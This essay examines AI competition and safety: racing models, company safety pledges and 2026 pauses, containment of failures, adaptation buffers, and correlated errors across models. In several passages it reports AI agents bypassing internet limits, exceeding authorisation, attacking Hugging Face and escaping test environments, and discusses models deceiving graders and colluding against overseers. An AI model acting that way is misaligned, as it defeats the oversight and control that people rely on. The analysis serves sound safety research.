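Adding more firms would not matter much if all of them were rational, knew the others were, and could see at once when one stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that under those conditions, their limit on how far two firms will go also holds for any number of firms. The last firm still in the race would prefer to stop, the second-to-last knows this, and so on back to the first.

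Trust is much harder to establish among many developers. *Racing to Ruin* also considers a firm that thinks its rival might never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that any given rival would respond to a pause by pausing too, and that the rivals' attitudes are independent. The chance that every rival would pause is then 90 per cent with one rival, 81 per cent with two and 59 per cent with five. This is the most convincing reason to think that having more developers at the frontier makes restraint harder, even if Polborn is right about the incentives.

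Fudenberg and Koh's model also has only two firms, so it leaves out the possibility that a third company far behind gains on both while they wait. A real leader has to decide which rivals to worry about, and Anthropic could reasonably worry more about Google than about DeepSeek. Real developers differ in how quickly they can move and how much danger they see, whereas the model's two firms differ only in their starting positions.

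### What the companies promised

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's care depends on the size of its lead. The change is also the clearest evidence that competition makes developers less careful, because Anthropic has the best safety grade of any company.

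OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found that the framework lets the chief executive reject the advice of OpenAI's safety group and deploy more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do so. A board committee oversees the decision. The analysis covers only what the document allows, which is weaker evidence that competition reduces care than a decision to use that permission would be. Still, under such a clause, one careless company could lead a more careful one to lower its standards without any contact between them.

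Governments may respond to rivals in the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could weaken both regulation and companies' own precautions. They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, so an American rush to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

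### What the companies did

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

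In late September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models after one of its agents got round limits on internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns.

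These decisions are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic models, in which no firm slows down unless the others do. OpenAI stopped while its competitors continued, and it seems to have fallen behind as a result. In the November index, its best model was still GPT-6 Astra, which scored 8 points below Anthropic's best.

But the pauses were short, and most came only after accidents. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the public got a new model at most seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* predicts such brief pauses from a leader that sees a high hazard and expects its rivals to keep racing, but any company also pauses when it finds a serious fault in a product.

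The pauses show that competition had not removed all restraint by the autumn of 2026. It may still have removed much of it, since nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have waited without rivals. Anthropic paused some of its training after giving up its pledge to do so, which suggests that written promises are a poor guide to conduct.

### Can competition reward safety?

The race models mostly leave out customers. In Gan's model, for example, companies compete for a final prize, and sales along the way don't affect their choices. Real companies have to sell their systems, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions. GPT-6.1's fault would have worried OpenAI's customers as well as its safety staff. Competition should therefore encourage safety where safety and reliability are the same thing.

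Developers also copy one another's precautions. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework cites similar documents from Anthropic and Meta to justify some of its principles, and that it has in turn influenced other companies' standards. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. A monopolist would have had no rivals whose precautions it could copy or be embarrassed not to match.

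A cautious company may slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, the others should slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's calculations, rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one company's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint by everyone. He adds that with a different kind of prize, they might not slow down at all. It has also been harder to make a commitment to slow down believable since February 2026.

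The greatest doubt is whether customers pay for the kind of safety that prevents catastrophes. A company that buys an AI system benefits if the system follows instructions. It gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the system to make a pathogen, and it may lose something if those safeguards also block harmless work. The company would bear only a tiny part of the damage from a pandemic, and it usually can't tell how likely one developer's system is to contribute to one. Developers with weak safeguards do not seem to have lost business so far, judging by xAI's defence contract.

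When developers copy each other, their standards can fall as easily as rise. OpenAI's framework includes precautions taken from competitors, but it also allows OpenAI to drop some if competitors do without them. Competition is therefore most likely to improve safety when a developer's precautions are visible and its customers benefit from them directly. Storing a model's weights securely, or deciding not to train a dangerous model, meets neither condition.

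## Can careful developers' systems contain one that fails?

If competition makes every developer more likely to fail, containing failures matters more. As calculated earlier, three developers are as safe as one only if containment works about two times in three. The rate varies by type of failure, though, because a hospital can restore its computers from backups after a hacking attack, but nobody can recall a biological virus that has reached ten cities.

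### The optimistic case

While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun argued that if someone with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI, smarter, well-behaved systems would take it down. In an interview, Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, he described this as "my good AI against your bad AI" and compared the good systems to a society's police and armies.

LeCun assumes that the good AIs are smarter, just as police usually outmatch criminals. If the systems were equally capable, the better-behaved one wouldn't always win. His answer therefore supports having a careful leader at least as much as having many comparable developers.

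Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, relies less on AI systems fighting one another. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people whoever the attacker is, an approach he calls defensive acceleration. In Wiblin and Harris's *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), he divides these technologies into four kinds: physical structures and communications that survive attack (such as Starlink's satellite internet), defences against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what to believe.

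Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that defenders can survive attackers having the advantage in one field, because other fields can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. The argument works for wars between states, where a country only has to hold out overall. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because excellent computer security doesn't protect people from smallpox.

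Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the idea to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may have killed everyone by 2030. His main objection is that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. One reader replied that AI systems would be designing those defences. If the best systems colluded against humanity, they could leave out whatever would stop them, or build it badly. Buterin's hope therefore seems to depend on several strong systems that do not collude, which is a point in favour of having separate developers.

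In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best evidence comes from software, where free automated tools have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had deeper access to the systems being tested.

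Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When malware first began to spread by itself, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. Older tools that only found flaws left a person to write the attack, but in July's government tests the leading American models turned known flaws into working attacks about three times in four.

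### Would equal resources be enough?

The critic who compared AGI projects to draws from an urn doubted that defenders with equal resources could protect humanity. Even the best-guarded people are hard to keep alive, and assassins have killed 8 per cent of US presidents in office. An AI is harder to destroy because it can run on many machines. The critic did think that strict control over who uses advanced computers would work as a defence.

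The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more hopeful argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest, split among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humanity should keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that humans can always copy the AI's strategy.

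If one of ten equal developers lost control of its systems, the other nine would start with nine tenths of the resources. On Christiano's assumption, the other developers could contain the rogue systems without destroying them, just by keeping up so that the rogue systems' share never grew.

Christiano did not think the assumption was exactly true. To copy a clever AI's strategy, people need an AI that is just as clever and does what they want, which may be slower or more expensive to build than one that doesn't. People may also be easy to manipulate. In the discussion below his post, Christiano said he was particularly concerned that people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

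Another objection is that an obedient AI would copy its owner's mistakes, while a misaligned one would be free to plan well. Christiano answered that an owner could ask for money and for continued control over the company that earned it, and leave the method to the AI. This is a good answer as long as the owner can tell whether they still have control.

The strategy-stealing assumption fails when one side wants to destroy something. If an AI finds a way to make money, 99 other groups can copy it and keep influence in proportion to their resources. But if the AI releases a pathogen, releasing 99 more would not protect anyone. The assumption is therefore a reasonable guide to contests over money, computing power or political support, but a poor guide to mass killing.

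Similarly, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use a model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* to show that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention if a system's harmful action is irreversible. This follows largely from their assumption that reviewers can't intercept the action before it happens. Their analysis of an arms race between attackers and defenders is more informative. Removing a dangerous ability from a system works against every later attacker, but detection methods lose their value as attackers improve, so defenders must keep renewing them.

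### What happens as both sides grow stronger?

AI will strengthen both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion, the attacker often gains at first and the defender gains later.

France's defences in 1940 show why. The Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, so the German army went round it. Defending half a border may be almost worthless, so defending all of it may be worth far more than twice as much. While both sides are weak, an attacker can find gaps in the defence, but once the defender has filled them all, extra strength on both sides no longer helps the attacker.

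Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The expected number of zero days is A × (N − D)/N. With 100 flaws, the expected number is 9 if each side finds 10. It rises to 25, the worst case, if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

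The formula assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because the defender already knows about more of what the attacker finds. New software helps the attacker by adding flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

Defenders eventually benefit if they can cover every point of attack and if attacks on covered points fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this applies to missiles, because a warship cannot fill the sky with interceptors, but they think it might apply to swarms of drones. They left pathogens to later work and did not consider AI systems that act on their own.

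### Software: installing the repair

To fix a security flaw in a computer, somebody has to find it, write a repair (a patch) and install the patch. AI most obviously speeds up finding flaws, as GPT-6 Cyber did for the Firefox browser, and can also help write patches. Installation depends on thousands of separate organisations, many of which run old equipment they cannot easily take out of service.

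The WannaCry attack of May 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It still infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. A patch can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, who wins can depend on how many patches defenders install. Suppose defenders install patches for only half of the flaws they find, and an attacker can still use the rest. The table again uses a system with 100 flaws.

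| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders install every patch | Usable if they install half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In this version of the model, better searching by both sides can turn the balance in the defenders' favour only if they install more than half of the patches. Most Firefox users should be well past that point because the browser updates itself, but a hospital with twenty-year-old scanners may not be.

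More developers could help find flaws if their models find different ones. They would help much less with installing fixes, which takes money, staff and permission to switch machines off. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power companies, and to fund rewards for reporting flaws beyond those in technology companies' products. Containment still looks most achievable in software, because most attacks on it are reversible and a patch costs almost nothing to copy.

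### Pathogens: making and delivering the protection

Defenders can stop an engineered pathogen before or after its release. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that before release, the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that a model's written instructions may not supply. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can track hazardous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, but they must all be in place beforehand, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

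After a release, the slowest step is physical. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine that December, and manufacturers still had to make billions of doses. A better AI could have shortened design by a couple of days at most. It might shorten trials by choosing better candidates, but people still have to become infected or produce antibodies before anyone knows whether a vaccine works.

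Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions suggest that a good defence would protect against many pathogens at once. Defenders could never cover every point of attack with separate vaccines, because there are far too many possible pathogens. Masks, clean air and broad antiviral drugs protect against many of them, including ones nobody has seen. If nearly everyone had such protection, defence could win. Providing it would take years of manufacturing and building work, most of which could start now.

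Pathogens are the clearest case for the weakest-link argument, because an additional careful developer does very little to contain the harm. Nine well-behaved systems can't get a vaccine through its trials nine times as fast as one, but a tenth developer with weak safeguards gives attackers another source of help.

### An AI system acting on its own: noticing it

To stop a misaligned AI, someone has to notice it, find where it is running and get control of those machines. In the closest real example, the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until a week after the attack ended.

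The attack gives some support to the containment premise, since Hugging Face used other developers' open-weight models to defend itself. But the attacking agents didn't try hard to stay hidden over the long term. The Pointers Gone Wild post describes a hypothetical superhuman system that deceives people and carries out plans over years or decades, which would be much harder to notice.

Additional developers do little to speed up detection when it matters most, because a developer's most capable system often runs internally first, where only that developer can watch it. Google's systems can look for an intruder on Google's network, but they can't monitor an unreleased model on Anthropic's.

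Gaining control of the machines could also become the slowest step in containing a rogue system. In another of the blog's examples, Russia rushes to build its own superhuman system, comes to trust it and lets it run more and more of the state. Other countries might realise too late that a hostile AI controlled a nuclear power, and they could not send in inspectors or cut off the electricity. Having better AI would help them less than it would against a rogue system in a commercial data centre, where the owner can shut the machines down.

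Other developers' systems could be very useful in containing a misaligned system of comparable ability, but how useful depends on whether defenders notice it early. If they do, these systems can work as fast as it does to search its code for hidden changes, trace its copies and repair what it has broken.

### How a lead gives defenders time

Each of these defences takes time, which careful developers can gain by reaching a dangerous ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why these developers might repeatedly get there first. As chips and training methods improve, reaching any given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more people can afford the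 same ability.

The same improvements also let the biggest spenders buy more ability for the same money, which is called the performance effect. A dangerous ability therefore appears first at a rich developer, then spreads to others while the rich developer builds a stronger model. The rich developer can use that model to repair flaws before others exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may fail in biotechnology, where even a stronger model might not be able to defend against an attack.

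In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. She thinks governments can't keep a fixed level of ability out of circulation for long, because it becomes cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

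Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that Deep Research, a tool it launched in February 2025, was close to giving novices meaningful help. She also warned that a buffer may be too short, and was much less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from AI systems smarter than they are.

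Adding developers tends to shorten the time defenders have between the leader reaching a dangerous ability and somebody releasing it without proper safeguards. Suppose each careless developer reaches that ability at a random time between 4 and 12 months after the leader. Defenders can then expect to have 8 months with one such developer, 6 with three, and 5 with seven. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should put more effort into adapting.

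### How much time have defenders had?

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got the full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

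Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that this kind of early access protects better than an equal amount of searching with an unrelated tool. If attackers later get an AI model much like the one defenders used, they will tend to find the same flaws, which defenders will already know about.

The estimates described earlier put open-weight models about four to nine months behind the frontier. The table applies these estimates to the two restricted models. For Mythos Preview, it counts from March 2026, when evaluators at METR tested an early version.

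| Restricted model | Start | Open match after four months | Open match after nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | June 2027 |

The British and American government tests in July suggest that four months was too short an estimate of Mythos Preview's buffer, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models at hacking. Some of those models may have been stronger than Mythos Preview, however, so Kimi K3's gap to Mythos Preview could have been smaller. If the nine-month estimate is right, the buffer was nearly over by the end of November 2026.

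It is harder to tell how quickly closed rivals catch up. OpenAI declared Astra "Critical" less than six months after METR tested Mythos Preview, but it used its own threshold, and an earlier OpenAI model may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. A closed rival ends the buffer only if attackers can get around its safeguards or steal the model.

Four to nine months is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself, and it may be enough for a well-run bank. Hospitals and power companies that were still vulnerable two months after Microsoft's 2017 patch would need a much better system for installing patches, and most of them are unlikely to get early access. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient" for this reason. For pathogens, the buffer is useful mainly for strengthening existing defences, because developing and testing a COVID-19 vaccine took more than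 nine months.

### Balance or lead?

The diversity argument depends on comparable systems that can check one another, but a lead gives defenders time. If a developer's rivals are one month behind, it has one month to help defenders before those rivals have the same ability. With a two-year lead, it can give defenders two years, but no other developer has a system that can match its own if that system fails.

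In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a commenter replied to Buterin that it might be acceptable for weaker systems to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones. It is hard to guarantee that the most powerful systems are aligned. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best safety grades in 2026, and their own agents still broke into other organisations. If the leading system fails, a long lead over its rivals makes the failure harder to contain.

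The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern gaps between different developers. Defenders need a long gap between the first developer to reach a dangerous ability and the first to make it available without effective safeguards. Containing a misaligned system requires several developers whose systems usually work as intended to be close in capability. A group of careful developers close together at the frontier, with everyone else far behind, would meet both needs.

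The frontier at the end of 2026 looks a little like that, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI several months ahead of the open-weight models. But Google's safeguards failed when FAR.AI tested them, and one of its models led the Intelligence Index shortly before Anthropic's latest release. Unless Google has since fixed its safeguards, restrictions at Anthropic may give defenders only the few weeks or months until Google's next model, however far behind the Chinese developers are.

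## Do AI systems from different developers fail independently?

Several comparable developers can contain one another's failures only if their systems don't fail together. Engineers have long faced the same problem with backup parts. An aircraft once crashed because a single vibration affected all three parallel parts of a system, and the system failed. Three AI developers may likewise offer less protection than three independent safeguards would.

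### One missile program, written 27 times

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running every version at once, and taking a majority vote. Voting greatly reduces errors if the versions fail independently. In that case, if each version is wrong on one input in a thousand, any given two are both wrong on only one in a million.

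Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own program from the same specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on another million tests and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

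Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared errors came from gaps in understanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Having the same teachers can't explain these errors, because every shared fault in the early analysis appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing works that way, AI developers' safety tests would tend to leave the faults that their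 systems share.

Some supporters of the voting method attacked the result. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. They had originally claimed only that separate versions may still help, but less than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial set of 200 tests. On a million new tests, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest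 one that contains them.

Using a different company's agent helped only a little. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs by different agents in which both programs failed at least one test. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed exactly the same tests.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of that 387 came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 tests and is easily outvoted by two better ones. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, apparently because their members shared the circle mistake, and voting can't correct an error that most of a group has made.

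### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They used a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

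Models from the same company agreed more, but on the Stanford data accuracy mattered much more than the company. Kim and colleagues estimate that having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement was more than 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On these figures, we should expect models from the leading developers to agree the most.

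Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. With real models, about 20 per cent got none. Part of the difference comes from reasonable agreement about weak candidates, but the result also shows that adding another check can help little when it resembles the existing ones.

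Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They matched each model with models of similar ability from other developers, so that closely related models would not distort the result. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy.

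This matters when models are used to grade or train other models, which Goel and colleagues call AI oversight. They tested nine models as judges and found that each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

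An AI judge is likely to approve an error it would have made itself. As models improve, people will find it harder to spot their mistakes and will probably rely more on AI judges. If the trend Goel and colleagues found continues, the judges will become more likely to miss those mistakes too. Similarity also makes models less useful as teachers. When a strong model learned from a weaker one's answers, it improved most on tasks where the two had differed.

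It is not settled, however, that models' errors become more similar as capability rises, because both of these studies treat every wrong option as equally plausible. Suppose a question has three wrong options, two of them implausible. Weak models may spread their guesses over all three, while strong models rule out the implausible ones, so any two strong models that answer wrongly will choose the same option. Similarity then appears to rise with capability even if the strong models share no flaw.

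The trend was the opposite on programming tasks, which have no list of wrong options. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages and found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Even so, a vote among three or five programs produced only about 44 per cent of the improvement that would have occurred if failures were independent. The figure fell below 30 per cent when one model had written all the programs.

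Nogueira and colleagues also found more overlap on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program must accept. If real, this pattern would be worrying, because catastrophes are more likely to begin in unusual conditions than in routine ones. But about twice as many tests used extreme inputs as ordinary ones, which alone would raise their measure of overlap.

### How many independent models are three models worth?

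In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and Spiro concluded that the three models act as a single forecaster with some noise.

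That conclusion is too strong, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, and this alone makes the errors correlate. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50 per cent to every question have errors with a correlation of 1. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives their combined forecast the accuracy of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so combining their forecasts was only as accurate as combining those of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

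| Average correlation | Three models are worth | Six models are worth | Ten models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If the errors of different models have a correlation of ρ, any number of models is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand developers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula is about averaging forecasts, so it is only a rough guide to containment, where one working system might be enough. But it suggests that most of the benefit of diversity comes from the first few developers, unless later ones are very different.

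### A correction for tempting answers

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to correct for tempting wrong answers. They compared 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of questions, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair, they calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong.

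They then estimated what that share would be by chance. The estimate depends on how often each of the two models is wrong, and on how often the other 36 models agree with one another when they get the same question wrong. The final score is

κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

Suppose two models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 11 per cent of the cases in which at least one is. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer is half that, or 5.6 per cent. If the observed share is 20 per cent, κ is 0.15. A κ of 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means the two models always fail together and in the same way.

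The correction can understate common failures. If nearly every model is prone to the same wrong answer, the correction treats their agreement on it as expected and removes part of that agreement from the score. But errors that every developer's system makes weaken the diversity argument most.

To find out which differences between models go with fewer shared failures, Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers in two ways. The first used a standard tool that measures how close two texts are in meaning. The second used a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers that compress much better together than separately have many patterns in common. To remove the effect of using the same letters, they repeated the comparison with each answer's characters shuffled and subtracted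 the similarity that this explained.

Pairs with more similar patterns tended to share more failures, with an average κ of 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs by meaning instead, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. The link between patterns and shared failure appeared on all ten sets of questions after they adjusted for ability and meaning.

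Their explanation is that patterns reflect how a model produces text, while meaning reflects only the result. Two models can reach the same answer through different processes, or different answers through similar ones, and these processes carry over to new tasks. All the models' answers were also fairly similar in meaning, which left little variation to use for prediction.

The link is consistent but weak. With ability and meaning held fixed, the correlation is −0.22, so patterns account for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. Nobody has yet shown that a group of models chosen because their patterns differ is safer. The result is still a reason not to judge diversity by counting companies or comparing what their models say.

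How alike AI systems appear also depends on what we assume independence would look like. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with this baseline and with the choice of models and questions, so there is no single correct figure. But student programs, AI-written programs, test answers and forecasts all show more shared failure than their baselines predict.

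### What makes models fail alike?

Shared training data is the most obvious cause of shared failures. All the major developers train on large parts of the public internet, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work to support the idea that models with the same data or base model fail in the same ways. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than two models with different ones.

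Models may also learn mistakes that people already make. Spiro found that the models were too confident about much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT's launch, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five topics, though, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

Training methods seem to matter more than network design. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability in models that had gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Mamba, a very different network design, did not seem to be enough to restore diversity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes the lack of diversity to a related step, training models towards the answers people prefer. If developers all reward similar behaviour, competition between them may do little to make their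 models different.

When one company trains its model on the outputs of another's, it could copy that model's flaws. If Chinese developers have done this with American models, as congressional investigators claim, some Chinese and American systems may be less independent than their developers' rivalry suggests. Developers rarely disclose such training, but outsiders occasionally find signs of an undisclosed link between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The companies had announced no link between the two. One model may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both may have come from the same base model.

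The evidence that shared staff and suppliers make failures less independent is only circumstantial. Researchers take methods with them when they change employers, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Developers also buy chips, cloud computing and training data from some of the same companies. A security flaw in a common supplier's product could expose several developers at once, however different their models are. Similarly, a flaw in a shared test environment could let all their agents escape.

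Separate teams can also fail in the same way because the task is hard. Knight and Leveson's students shared no code and did not discuss the project with each other, but they made mistakes in the same places. Developers with no shared data, staff or suppliers might likewise all fail at something as hard as making an AI system pursue the aims they intend.

### Would misaligned systems go wrong together?

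All these studies count wrong answers, faulty programs or bad forecasts, whereas misalignment concerns what a system is trying to do. Two models can share a false belief about chemistry and still have different aims. They could also make different factual errors but both learn to deceive the people grading them, because both developers rewarded results that merely looked good. Shared mistakes on test questions are a reason to suspect shared misalignment, but they don't measure it.

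The closest real evidence is that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all reportedly got out of test environments in 2026. Similar training could explain these escapes, but so could badly built tests. The agents also faced different tests, so the incidents can't show how often two of them would misbehave in the same situation.

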